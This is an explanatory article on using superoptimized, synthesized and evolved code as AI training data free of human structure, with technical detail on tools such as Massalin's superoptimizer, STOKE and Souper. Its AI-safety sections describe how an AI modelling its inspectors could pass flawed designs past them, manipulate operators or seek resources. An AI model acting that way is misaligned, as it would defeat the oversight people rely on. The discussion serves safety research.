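# Superoptimized, evolved and synthesized code as training data without human structure

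## Why train an AI on code that no human wrote

Machine-generated code is code that an automatic search found and no person wrote. It has three main sources. A superoptimizer searches for the shortest or fastest program equivalent to a given one. Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, selects the better ones, and recombines and mutates them. Program synthesis searches for a program that meets a specification of what it must do, given as a reference program, a formula or examples of inputs and outputs. Code that a chatbot writes is different, because the chatbot's model learned to program from human text.

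Code that no human wrote interests AI safety researchers because it lacks human structure. Widely used language models learn to predict text that people wrote, and in doing so they learn a good deal about those people. An AI's human model is whatever lets it predict human thought, preferences or behaviour. A domain-restricted AI would be capable in one technical field and know little outside it, so it would largely lack a human model. Programming is an obvious field to try because a computer can check a program by running it, and because programs that no human wrote are available.

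### Learning by predicting the next token

The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the standard training procedure in two stages. Engineers first build a tokenizer, a program that cuts documents into short strings called tokens (a word, a piece of a word, a bracket). They then train a model to predict the distribution of each token given all the tokens before it. This idea is older than electronic computers. Markov noticed that it can model natural language, and Shannon later used single characters as tokens and a look-up table instead of a neural network.

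At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The measure of failure is the average next-token loss, for which Sebastian Raschka's *next token prediction* gives the usual formula:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token that actually came next, p is the probability the model gave it, and the sum runs over N positions. A token given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and one given a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step to lower the average.

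The formula weights all tokens equally, so a word in a comment counts as much as the condition of a loop. Anything that makes the next token easier to predict lowers the loss, whether it is a fact about arithmetic or about the author. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe this kind of training as a way of learning about both language and the world, and authors are part of that world. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Because these characteristics persist, a model that infers them can predict the speaker better. Several researchers have therefore proposed that training on human text teaches models to simulate the people in it. This is still a hypothesis, but the pressure to infer personas follows directly from the loss.

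### What human-written code holds besides its function

One might expect code to be exempt. A sorting routine has no opinions. But programmers write for each other as well as for the machine, and Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness*, accordingly speak of two channels, one to computers and one to humans. Names, formatting and the order in which methods appear do not affect what a program does. Yet names alone take up almost 70% of the characters. Consider a small function in the language C:

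```c
/* Count the users who have logged in since the cutoff. */
int count_active_users(struct user *users, int n, long cutoff)
{
    int count = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (users[i].last_login >= cutoff)
            count++;
    }
    return count;
}
```

and the same function after someone has stripped it:

```c
int f(struct a*b,int c,long d){int e=0;for(int g=0;g<c;g++)if(b[g].h>=d)e++;return e;}
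```

A function that counts users who have stopped logging in can be written with descriptive names or arbitrary ones, and a compiler turns both versions into the same instructions. A model that learns to predict the version with descriptive names, and thousands of programs like it, also learns that users exist, that they log in, and that somebody cares how many have stopped. The version with arbitrary names contains only a loop, a comparison and a counter.

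Layout is a smaller item and easier to measure. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 100,000 source files in each of several languages and removed the indentation, spaces and line breaks that the language does not require. The number of tokens fell by 14.7% in Java and 13.2% in both C# and C++, but by only 4% in Python, because its grammar depends on indentation. On average, ten language models completed the unformatted code about as well as formatted code, so layout seems to help mainly human readers.

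Comments are for human readers. Under *Linux kernel coding style*, a guide for contributors to the operating system, comments should explain what the code does and possibly why, while the code itself should show how. A corpus with good comments is therefore partly a record of human purposes.

The division of a program into parts is the least obvious of the human features, but at least some of it is there for the reader. The same guide recommends functions that do one thing, fit on one or two screens, and have no more than three levels of indentation. It limits each function to five to ten local variables because a human brain can keep track of about seven things. It also recommends helper functions with descriptive names, which the compiler can merge back into their callers where speed matters.

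The figure of seven has some experimental support. In *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (2021), Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan showed fifteen people ten pairs such as "x = 4" for two seconds each, then asked for the values in random order. Participants recalled 6.5 values on average when the variables were single letters and 7.2 when they were common nouns, but the difference was not statistically significant. Results varied widely, with five of the fifteen averaging nine or better. Remembering digits without distraction is also easier than following a real program. Earlier studies that Crichton and colleagues review found that people make more memory errors when one goal sits inside another, as in deeply nested code.

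Actual code stays well within these limits. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Code In Practice*, measured about 1.7 million functions from popular open-source projects of Apache, Google and Microsoft. Depending on the language, the median function has between three and ten lines and takes at most two arguments. Reviewers tend to object to much longer functions. In *What reviewers call a Long Method is a length* (2026), the length above which each of ten code reviewers tended to call a method too long ranged from 17 to 34 lines, with a median of 21. Long methods also take more work to maintain. After following the history of some 785,000 Java methods, Chowdhury, Uddin and Holmes (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java*, advised developers to keep methods under 24 lines to reduce later maintenance. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming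 Language Corpora* (2018) raises the possibility that programmers also keep to simple and repetitive phrasing because code is hard to read.

Code carries marks of the individual who wrote it, as well as of programmers in general. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave language models one sample from each of 500 C++ programmers and asked which of them had written another piece of code. The best accuracy was 65%, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. Among 686 Java programmers, it was 68.7%. The samples came from public repositories, so the models may have relied partly on what each person was working on rather than how that person writes. That explanation does not fit an older result that Choi and colleagues cite, in which a classifier trained on features of the code's syntax told apart 1,600 programming contestants, who had all solved the same problems, with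 94% accuracy.

### The case against human models

The fullest argument for keeping an AI ignorant of people comes from Ramana Kumar, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Their *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) distinguishes what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approval after a quick look. A human model captures the procedures, so an AI that optimizes against such a model can produce results that people judge to be good but would not want on reflection.

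Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a transit system. Engineers ask an AI to design one for a new city, try it first on invented data, and get back designs that look sensible and come with arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the engineers should go ahead with the real city depends on whether the AI models people. If it does not, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design, because the AI had no way to optimize for how the design looks to people. If it does, the design may look good because of the AI's model of the engineers.

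Suppose one design in ten is good, every good design passes inspection, and 5% of the bad designs from an AI ignorant of people also pass. A design that has passed is then good with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%. If the AI knows its inspectors well enough to get 60% of its bad designs past them, that probability drops to 16%. The inspection is the same in both cases, but in the second it is no longer an independent audit. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a human model raises the mutual information (the amount that one thing reveals about another) between the AI's outputs and the human judgement meant to check them. They compare this to a student who prepares by studying past tests, which makes the student's score a less reliable measure of how well they know the subject.

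Keeping an AI ignorant of humans does not entirely remove the risk that it will fool them. Engineers who reject a flawed design will repair the system and try again, and over many rounds this selects for systems that happen to fool them. But this selection happens only between versions, so relatively few times, while an AI with a model of humans can select for what fools them within every computation.

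The other main argument is that even a sound theory of safe AI might be implemented with bugs, and the consequences then depend on what the faulty system has learned. If a programmer gets the sign of the objective wrong, a system meant to solve puzzles avoids solving them, but a system meant to satisfy human preferences works against them. A system with a good psychological model of its operators can also predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook, so it can easily manipulate them. An AI that accurately encodes human values also gives third parties something to threaten. Kumar and Garrabrant add two more speculative worries. A detailed simulation of a person might itself suffer, and predicting agents might produce agent-like parts inside the system, though they think human models increase the second risk only slightly.

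None of this shows that a system without a human model would be useful. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that human preferences are the most direct source of information about what is useful, that people are bad at writing complete specifications, and that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them. They call for more practical work on systems without human models. They also say that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world seems much less likely to develop a human model than one trained on human text and video. Machine-generated code is a natural candidate for this kind of training data, since it is also produced by a procedure.

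### STEM AI

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger developed the idea into a more specific proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, while using transparency tools, which inspect a network's internal workings, to make sure it was not reasoning about anything outside its sandbox. Much of the appeal is economic, because solutions to purely technical problems such as protein folding and nanotechnology would be worth a great deal even from a system that could not hold a conversation.

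Hubinger was cautious about the prospects. A sufficiently powerful STEM AI might still acquire goals that put it at odds with people. It might also build another model that thinks about everything else, while itself thinking only about its permitted subject. It couldn't help make later AI systems safe, because that problem is about people and what they want. The result could be a world with much more powerful technology and no better understanding of how to control it.

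Other researchers have since limited what a model knows by choosing its training data, though with narrower aims. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) mentions training on a limited dataset as one way to limit an AI agent's abilities. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered out documents related to biological weapons to see whether the model would durably lack that knowledge while keeping the rest. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a filter that removed discussion of AI itself, which made up 9.3% of the main training data, and left scores on capability tests comparable. A filter can find topics like these by their vocabulary. It can't remove human influence from code the same way, because that influence is present even in the variable names, and this is the reason to consider code that no human wrote.

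### The objection from oversight

Garrabrant defended the position in a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, which Bensinger edited and published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (2021). Shah agreed that a system which models people is close to one which manipulates them. But he objected that many safety proposals rely on people overseeing how an AI reasons, and a system under such oversight will learn about its overseers. Insisting on a system without a human model therefore means giving up this oversight and possibly a large gain in safety.

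The argument depends on the kind of feedback the system gets. Feedback on results can be nearly independent of people, as when a program passes or fails its tests. Feedback on process, where someone judges whether the steps were reasonable, also transmits the judge's habits of thought. Shah guessed that process feedback would multiply the human information in the system by ten for a task like physics, a number Shah admitted making up, but would make little difference for sales or marketing, which already involve a lot of information about people. Without process feedback, a system has to develop its own way of reasoning, through something like evolution, and the result may be too alien for anyone to follow.

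Garrabrant did not deny this, but thought the two risks were different in kind, with neither obviously smaller. Garrabrant's reason for preferring an AI ignorant of humans had also shifted since 2019, towards the limits of what inspection could reveal. With twenty years of work, inspectors might be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about humans, but telling honest thinking about humans from manipulative thinking about them looked hopeless. Shah was more optimistic about inspection and more worried about highly capable systems. A STEM AI somewhat smarter than people might be safe because it knows nothing about them, but a far more capable one that sought resources would have reason to study the outside world and could learn about its operators quickly. Both thought the plan to build AI without human models was unlikely to work, but Garrabrant wanted to pursue it because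 the other plans also looked bad.

A model trained only on machine-generated code, and scored only by running its programs, would be an extreme case in this dispute because it would get feedback only on results, not on process. Its programs would presumably resemble its training data, with no names or comments to help a human auditor, so the audit that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to make more independent would also be harder to do by reading the code. Auditors could still run the programs to test them against a specification, but only for the behavior the specification covers.

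### Two separate questions

Whether machine-generated code is free of information about people and whether it would train a good model are largely separate questions. Random noise contains nothing about people, but a model learns nothing from it. Models do learn a great deal from public repositories of human-written code, which are full of information about the people who wrote it.

Experiments can at least partly answer the first question. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 small language models, five each on English stories, Python, C functions, and the same C functions as assembly language and as machine code. Parra then tested how well the models' internal activity on English text predicted the brain responses of people who had read or heard the same text. On one set of brain scans, the correlation was 0.122 for the models trained on stories and 0.069 for those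 trained on code, only slightly above the 0.064 for untrained models. A second dataset gave a similar gap, and two others showed no reliable difference between stories and code. The code models were barely more brain-like than untrained ones even though the Python corpus kept the names its programmers had chosen and the assembly kept the names of the C functions. But a model could still learn about people from code. Resemblance to brain activity during reading is very different from the ability to predict what an engineer will approve of, and the authorship results of Choi and colleagues show that human-written code holds plenty of personal information for a model able to use it.

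The second question is harder to isolate because a model may learn about both people and computation from the human features of code. For example, a name like count_active_users contains information about people and about what the next ten lines will compute.

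## Code found by superoptimizers and program synthesizers

Compilers translate source code into instructions, the elementary operations of a processor, such as adding two numbers or copying one. They discard names like count_active_users, and the instructions work mostly on a few fixed storage slots called registers. Compilers largely follow fixed rules, and their output is usually good but not the best possible. Superoptimizers try to improve this output, usually one short stretch of instructions at a time. The stretch normally comes from human-written code, but the search uses only what the stretch computes.

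### Trying every sequence in order of length

*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) introduced the name and the simplest method. The tool generates every one-instruction program, then every two-instruction program, and so on, until it finds one that computes the same function as the original program. Because it has already rejected every shorter program, this first match is as short as possible.

Nearly all the work is rejecting wrong programs, so the speed of rejection determines how far the search can get. Massalin's first version turned each candidate into a logical formula and compared it with the formula for the original. It tested about 40 candidates a second, which was enough for programs of up to three instructions. The next version ran each candidate on a few inputs instead, and could test 50,000 a second. For signum, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and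 0 for zero, the first three inputs were −1000, 0 and 456. A candidate that always gives the same answer fails by the second test, and one that returns its input unchanged fails the first. Candidates that passed these tests then had to give the right answer for every integer from −1024 to 1024.

It also skips any program containing a sequence of instructions that a shorter one could replace. Copying register A to register B and then B back to A has the same effect as the first copy alone, so no shortest program contains that pair. The tool keeps tables of such sequences, which a person can fill in by hand or the tool can generate automatically.

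Passing tests does not prove that a program is correct. Massalin checked the surviving programs by hand and never found a wrong one, but in 2006 Bansal and Aiken, in *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers*, reported a number of program pairs that agreed on all their test inputs but were not equivalent. For example, a program that checks whether two computed values are equal will almost always answer no on random inputs, so tests can hardly distinguish it from a program that always answers no. Bansal and Aiken therefore sent every candidate that passed the tests to a solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. The solver either proves the two programs equivalent or finds an input on which they differ.

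Massalin's tool worked on one function at a time, as an aid to a programmer. Bansal and Aiken instead collected instruction sequences from many compiled programs, searched for smaller or faster replacements for all of them together, and stored the results in a database of rewrite rules. They treated sequences that differ only in which registers they use as one, which together with some pruning reduced the possible three-instruction sequences from 162 billion to 3.1 billion. The database held about 3,000 rules that make code smaller and 2,100 that make it faster. Applying it to a complete program took less than two seconds.

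### Signum in four instructions

A person would write signum in C with two comparisons:

```c
int signum(int x)
{
    if (x > 0) return 1;
    if (x < 0) return -1;
    return 0;
}
```

The compiler that Massalin used turned a function like this into nine instructions for a Motorola 68020 processor. Massalin estimated that most people writing the instructions themselves would need eight, and clever programmers six. The superoptimizer found four:

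```
add.l   d0,d0     d0 becomes d0 + d0
subx.l  d1,d1     d1 becomes d1 - d1 - carry
negx.l  d0        d0 becomes 0 - d0 - carry
addx.l  d1,d1     d1 becomes d1 + d1 + carry
```

The input x starts in register d0, and the answer ends up in d1. Arithmetic instructions also set the carry, a single bit that becomes 1 when an addition carries past the leftmost bit of the register or a subtraction has to borrow. Negative numbers have a 1 as their leftmost bit, so doubling one moves that 1 into the carry.

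| After the instruction | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| add | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 14, carry 0 |
| subx | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
| negx | d0 = 9, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −14, carry 1 |
| addx | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

The second instruction subtracts both d1 and the carry from d1, which leaves −1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise, whatever d1 held before. The third instruction sets the carry if x was not zero. It also computes a number, 9 or −14 in these examples, but no later instruction uses it. The last instruction doubles d1 and adds the carry, giving −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 for the negative input, 0 for zero, and 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 for the positive one. The same function takes only three instructions on Intel's 8086 processor.

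### Random search

Enumeration guarantees a shortest program but becomes too slow after about a dozen instructions. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2013), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gave up the guarantee. Their tool, STOKE, holds one current program of up to 50 instructions and repeatedly proposes a random change to it. The change may replace an instruction's operation or one of its operands, swap two instructions, or replace a whole instruction with a random one or an empty slot. Whether STOKE keeps the change depends on a cost:

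cost = wrong output bits + error penalties + predicted running time

To get the first term, STOKE runs the program on a set of test inputs, 32 by default, and counts the bits in which its results differ from those of the original. The penalties are for errors such as reading from an invalid memory address. The predicted running time is the sum of the typical delays of the instructions, because timing each candidate properly would take too long. If the current program costs c and the changed one costs c*, then

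probability of keeping the change = min(1, exp(−β · (c* − c)))

with β set to 0.1. STOKE always keeps an improvement. It keeps a change that raises the cost by 10 with probability e⁻¹, or 37%, and one that raises it by 50 with probability 0.7%. Accepting some bad changes lets the search get out of dead ends where every single change makes things worse.

Counting the wrong bits in a program's output, instead of just marking the program right or wrong, shows the search which incorrect programs are closer to correct. Schkufza and colleagues found that it also helps to give credit, minus a small penalty, for a correct value in the wrong register. On their main example, the stricter count did hardly better than pure random search in the time the lenient one took to find a correct program. Once a program passes all the tests, a solver tries to prove it equivalent to the original. If the proof fails,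 the solver's counterexample becomes another test.

An early version of STOKE started from unoptimized compiled code and consistently improved it to the level of gcc -O3, a standard compiler at a high optimization setting, but it rarely matched expert programmers. Experts sometimes use a different algorithm, which a series of small improvements to the compiler's algorithm can't reach. STOKE would have to build the new program beside the old one, making the code slower as it went, and delete the old one only at the end. STOKE therefore now works in two phases. The first starts from random instructions and searches only for correct programs, ignoring speed. The second starts from those programs and the original, and optimizes for both correctness and speed.

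STOKE's main example is the Montgomery multiplication kernel of OpenSSL, a cryptography library. The kernel multiplies two 64-bit numbers, one of which is passed in two halves, and adds two more numbers to the 128-bit product. STOKE started from 116 lines of unoptimized code and reduced them to 11 instructions. The result was 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times faster than the gcc -O3 version, and slightly faster than the assembly that experts had written by hand for OpenSSL. The gcc version does four separate multiplications and combines the results, while STOKE's uses a single instruction that produces the whole 128-bit product. Schkufza and colleagues believe that no faster program exists for that processor, but a random search can't prove this.

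Scoring programs by how many output bits they get wrong fails when a useless program gets almost every bit right. For example, rounding a number up to the next power of two requires an output with exactly one bit set, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by only one bit per test. That program scores very well, but no series of gradual improvements leads from it to a correct one. STOKE's first phase failed on this task and two others with the same property, out of 25 bit-manipulation tasks from the programming handbook *Hacker's Delight*. In all three cases, the second phase still improved the original code to about the level of a standard compiler's output.

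### Search by solver

A solver can also do the searching itself. It has to determine whether there exists a program that gives the right output for all inputs, but solvers handle "there exists" and "for all" badly when they are nested in one formula. Counterexample-guided synthesis separates them. *HieraSynth* (Lu and Bodík, 2025) describes it as a loop between a proposer and a challenger. The proposer looks for a program that is right on a short list of inputs. The challenger looks for any input on which that program is wrong and adds it to the list. The loop ends when the challenger proves that no such input exists, or when the proposer proves that no allowed program is right on every input in the list.

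*A Synthesizing Superoptimizer* (Sasnauskas, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes Souper, a tool built around this loop. Souper works on the intermediate code that LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, produces between source code and processor instructions. It first looks for a replacement that needs no new instructions, only a constant or an existing value. If none exists, it allows one new instruction, then two, and so on.

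One case comes from the Windows kernel. Two instructions shift an 8-bit number x three places to the right, which drops its last three bits, and then test whether the result is zero. A search for something cheaper might go like this:

| New instructions allowed | Known inputs and correct answers | Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0: yes | always yes | 200 |
| 0 | 0: yes; 200: no | none possible | |
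| 1 | 0: yes; 200: no | x < 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 0: yes; 50, 200: no | x < 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 0, 7: yes; 50, 200: no | x < 20 | 8 |
| 1 | 0, 7: yes; 8, 50, 200: no | x < 8 | none |

Souper did find the replacement x < 8, but the steps leading to it here are invented, since a solver may return any proposal or counterexample that fits. Five inputs were enough to determine the constant. Trying all 256 possible constants would also have been feasible here, but a 64-bit constant has about 18 billion billion possible values.

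While compiling LLVM, Souper found about 7,900 distinct improvements and applied them 85,000 times. In a mode that only replaced computed values with constants, it made the compiler Clang 4.4% smaller but 2% slower. Sasnauskas and colleagues could not explain the slowdown. Compiler developers also ran Souper on code from Windows and added 40 of its improvements, in more general form, to Microsoft's Visual C++ compiler by hand.

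### What the programs look like

These programs often use arithmetic where people would write a condition. Souper replaced a choice between 20 and 40, based on a one-bit flag, with 40 shifted right by the flag. Massalin's tool found a program that computes the smaller of X and Y by subtracting Y from X and using the carry to make a mask, a register filled with ones if X was smaller or zeros if it was not. The program then ANDs the mask with the difference, which leaves either X − Y or 0, and adds Y.

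This relies heavily on the carry, as signum does. In 1992 Granlund and Kenner, in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, ran a similar enumeration for IBM's RS/6000 processor. Their tool found a program that tests whether x is zero by computing −x, then adding x and the carry to it. Because x and −x cancel out, the result is the carry from the first step, which is the answer. Some of the processor's architects had led Granlund and Kenner to believe that such short sequences didn't exist for many of the comparisons they tried.

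Branches are missing partly because people left them out of the search. Massalin excluded jumps from the instruction set when looking for an absolute-value program, and noted that the usual method with a jump is shorter. Souper's internal language has no branches. But a search can favor arithmetic even when branches are available. Bansal and Aiken allowed one branch in each candidate, and many of the rules they found still reduce the number of branches, because branches can be slow on modern processors.

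The programs also don't divide into parts the way human-written code does. For example, the C expression a + (b <= c) adds 1 to a if b is at most c. A programmer could put the comparison in its own function. For unsigned numbers on the RS/6000, the code found by Granlund and Kenner's tool used three instructions for the comparison alone but only two for the whole expression. The comparison leaves its result in the carry bit, and the processor has an instruction that adds the carry to a number but none that copies it into a register. Splitting off the comparison would therefore make the code longer.

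Sometimes the search produces code that is more natural than the human-written code it started from. One task from *Hacker's Delight* is to cycle a variable through three values, a, b and c. The book recommends a dense formula of masks and bit operations for processors without a conditional-move instruction, which copies a value only if some condition holds. Schkufza and colleagues gave STOKE this formula on a processor that has the instruction. gcc translated the formula literally, but STOKE produced five instructions built on conditional moves, close to how a person would explain the task. The instruction set, as well as the search, therefore affects whether the result looks strange.

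A search also satisfies its specification literally. The C language leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large, and a compiler may assume that these cases never arise. Souper uses this freedom wherever it makes code more efficient. Sasnauskas and colleagues found that several standard benchmark programs then misbehaved, because they performed such operations and had worked only by luck. When they ran the tests of an LLVM compiler that Souper had optimized, 92 of about 17,000 failed. They suspected the same cause but had not confirmed it.

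### Regularities

Convoluted code could still be regular, and a model can learn only from regular code. Massalin noticed that similar ideas kept coming up in different programs. The same pair of instructions extracts the sign in the programs for signum and absolute value. The programs for minimum and maximum select one of two values in the same way.

The programs for multiplying by a constant show the same thing. To multiply x by 39, the tool's program computes 4x, adds x to get 5x, shifts left by three places to get 40x, and subtracts x. Its program for 625 starts with the same instructions, then shifts 39x left by four places to get 624x and adds x. Although nothing marks the shared part as a unit, a reader or model that has learned the program for 39 has already learned five of the seven instructions in the program for 625.

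Massalin's longest example converts decimal numbers to binary. The input stores each decimal digit in four bits, so adjacent digits H and L have the value 16H + L but represent the number 10H + L. A person would isolate H, multiply it by 10 and add L. The tool found a six-instruction program that isolates 16H, shifts it to get 2H, and subtracts 2H from the original value three times to remove the surplus 6H.

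The eight-digit converter starts with the same six instructions but uses a wider mask, so one pass converts four pairs of digits in a single register. The next eight instructions join these into two four-digit numbers. The upper two digits of each number count 256 times instead of 100 times, and the code removes the surplus of 156 as 128 + 32 − 4. The last four instructions join the two halves by removing a surplus of 55,536, the difference between 65,536 and 10,000. All three stages subtract a surplus, each at a different scale. At 18 instructions, the program was too long for a single search, so Massalin produced it in three pieces. The division into stages may therefore reflect how Massalin ran the search, although the tool found the method of subtracting the surplus when it solved the two-digit problem.

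Bansal and Aiken's optimizer applied the rules in its database 28,593 times on a set of standard benchmark programs. A handful of rules accounted for about 65% of those applications, and another 474 were each applied ten times or fewer. Rules learned from the benchmarks also covered 97% of the improvements the system could make to the Firefox browser, which it had not been trained on. Much of this repetition probably comes from the compiler, which repeatedly produces the same wasteful sequences, so it is weaker evidence of how regular the replacements are.

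The choice between equally short programs can also be arbitrary. Granlund and Kenner's tool found six two-instruction programs for testing whether a number is at least zero. Two differ only in which instruction adds 1, and another two only in how they flip all the bits. A search that stops at its first match would choose among them only by the order in which it tries instructions.

### Length, loops and memory

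With n instructions to choose from, there are at least nᵏ programs of length k. Bansal and Aiken's system checked 500,000 candidates a second, so one processor needed less than two hours for the 3.1 billion three-instruction sequences. Going from two instructions to three multiplied the number of candidates by about 2,600. If adding a fourth instruction multiplied it by the same factor, the search would take about half a year.

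Tools have therefore had to choose between long programs and large instruction sets. Lu and Bodík collected the best results from earlier tools that search exhaustively and found that they roughly follow k = 84.4 / ln(n) − 14.07, where k is the length of the program and n is the number of instructions the tool can choose from. By this formula, a tool can write programs of about 14 instructions if it chooses from 20, about 7 if it chooses from 50, and fewer than 2 if it chooses from 200. Modern processors make this problem worse because their vector instructions, which process many numbers at once, can make the instruction set ten times larger.

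| Tool | Search | Program length reached | Instructions to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massalin, 1987 | enumeration | 12 | 10 to 15 |
| Bansal and Aiken, 2006 | enumeration | 3 | about 300 |
| STOKE, 2013 | random | 11 (Montgomery kernel) | several hundred |
| Souper, 2017 | solver | 6 | 61 |
| HieraSynth, 2025 | solver, divided | 8 | 212 |
| HieraSynth, 2025 | solver, divided | 6 | 714 |

HieraSynth gets past the earlier limit by dividing the instruction set rather than the program. Suppose a program has three slots, each of which can hold `add`, `subtract`, `and` or `or`. HieraSynth puts the first two instructions in one group and the last two in another, then gives the solver smaller problems, such as finding a program with two instructions from the first group and one from the second. If the solver proves that a problem has no solution, HieraSynth rules out every program that problem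 covers. If the solver runs out of time, HieraSynth splits the problem further. For one eight-instruction program, HieraSynth needed about 500 problems instead of potentially millions. With an hour on 72 processor cores for each task, it found programs for 24 of 26 vector tasks and proved 19 of them optimal under its estimate of running time.

Loops have proved harder. Bansal and Aiken give the example of a loop that goes through a linked list, a chain of records in memory, and doubles the number in each. Their rules reduced the loop's body from nine instructions to five, but an ordinary optimizing compiler needs only three. The compiler keeps the program's place in the list in a register between iterations, while the superoptimizer works on one iteration at a time, so its code has to load the position from memory and store it back each time. STOKE produced the same rewrite, with the same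 shortcoming. Sasnauskas and colleagues mention that later work on STOKE, together with a separate equivalence checker, can handle loops.

Memory was the other early obstacle, because a pointer can refer to any address. Massalin's formulas became far too large even for a machine with 256 bytes of memory. Bansal and Aiken confined test runs to a small block of memory and had the solver check whether two addresses might be the same. Souper left memory out.

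*Minotaur* (Liu, Mada and Regehr, 2023) describes a solver-based tool that handles branches, floating-point numbers and 165 special vector operations. For each instruction in a function, Minotaur extracts the few steps that lead up to it, including reads from memory and branch conditions, and looks for a faster way to compute the same value. In a loop from the compression program gzip, LLVM's code reversed a block of 32 characters, compared each with a full stop, and reversed the results again. Minotaur removed both reversals, cutting the work from 13 of the processor's internal steps to 3. On an Intel processor, it made a library for arithmetic on very large numbers 7.3% faster on average, and a standard set of benchmarks 1.5% faster.

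Compiling the benchmarks with Minotaur took 2,337 minutes the first time, instead of 3, but once it had stored its results, later runs were only slightly slower than normal. According to Lu and Bodík, the replacements Minotaur finds in practice are a single instruction long. Only 3 of the 324 rewrites in one test collection involved memory. Minotaur also doesn't look across loop iterations, so it can't optimize the whole of a function like count_active_users, which has a loop and reads from memory. At best it could improve a few instructions inside the loop.

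Even at these lengths, searching for a whole program at once can find better code than searching for part of it. Lu and Bodík worked on a function from Highway, a library of vector operations. The function compares 128-bit numbers stored in two 64-bit halves, and the existing version compiled to 18 instructions with an estimated cost of 28. An early version of their tool could not search for the whole function, so they assumed that any good program would start with the same two comparisons as the human one, and searched only for the rest. This reduced the estimate to 13, and Highway's developers adopted the result, which Lu and Bodík thought was optimal. A later version of the tool searched for the whole function without that assumption and found a seven-instruction program with an estimate of 11, which merged one of the two comparisons with a later step.

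## Code produced by genetic programming

Like STOKE, genetic programming changes programs at random, but it works on a population of them and builds new programs from pieces of old ones. It does not guarantee that the result is the shortest program, and it usually provides no proof that the result is correct. But it can produce far longer programs than any superoptimizer can, up to hundreds of millions of instructions, although nearly all of them may do nothing.

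### One generation

The most common form of genetic programming represents a program as a tree. The leaves are inputs, every other node is a function applied to the branches below it, and the value at the root is the output. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, evolved such trees to solve a standard test problem, the 6-input multiplexer. Two of its inputs form an address, and the correct output is whichever of the other four inputs the address points to. If D0 and D1 are the address, the task is:

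| D1 | D0 | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | D2 |
| 0 | 1 | D3 |
| 1 | 0 | D4 |
| 1 | 1 | D5 |

The trees can use four functions: AND, OR, NAND (the opposite of AND) and NOR (the opposite of OR).

Each generation begins by testing every tree on all 64 combinations of the six binary inputs. A tree's fitness is the number of combinations for which it gives the right output. A tree that always outputs 0 scores 32. A tree consisting only of the leaf D2 scores 40, because it is right in all 16 cases where the address points to D2 and, by chance, in half of the other 48.

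Selection then decides which trees become parents. Langdon's program draws seven trees at random, takes the fittest as the first parent, and draws again for the second. To combine them, subtree crossover picks a random node in each parent, cuts off the first parent's branch at that node, and inserts a copy of the second parent's branch. For example:

```
first parent    OR(AND(D1, D4), AND(NOR(D1, D1), D2))
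second parent   OR(AND(D0, D3), AND(NOR(D0, D0), D2))
child           OR(AND(D1, D4), AND(NOR(D1, D1),
                   OR(AND(D0, D3), AND(NOR(D0, D0), D2))))
```

The first parent outputs D4 if D1 is 1 and D2 otherwise, so it ignores D0 and scores 48. The second ignores D1 and also scores 48. Crossover has replaced the last leaf of the first parent with the whole second parent. The child scores 56 and is wrong only when the address points to D5 and D5 differs from D4. Replacing the leaf D4 in a similar way would solve the problem with a tree of 25 nodes. Each parent has nine nodes, so crossover picks this pair of nodes once in 81 tries, and many other pairs would give a worse child.

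Most systems also use mutation, which replaces a random branch with a newly generated one. Langdon left it out and produced every child by crossover. Once there are enough children to replace the whole population, the next generation begins.

### Code that has no effect

This procedure does not penalize useless code, which is easy to form from the four functions. For example, OR(x, AND(y, NOR(y, y))) always equals x, whatever trees x and y stand for. NOR(y, y) is the opposite of y, so the AND always outputs 0, and OR with 0 leaves x unchanged. Because y appears three times, a y of 1,000 nodes adds more than 3,000 nodes to the program without changing what it computes.

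Code in an evolved program that doesn't affect the program's output is called an intron, after the stretches of DNA inside genes that do not code for protein. According to *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025), early studies found that introns make up most of the code in evolved programs. Growth in program size without a matching gain in performance is called bloat.

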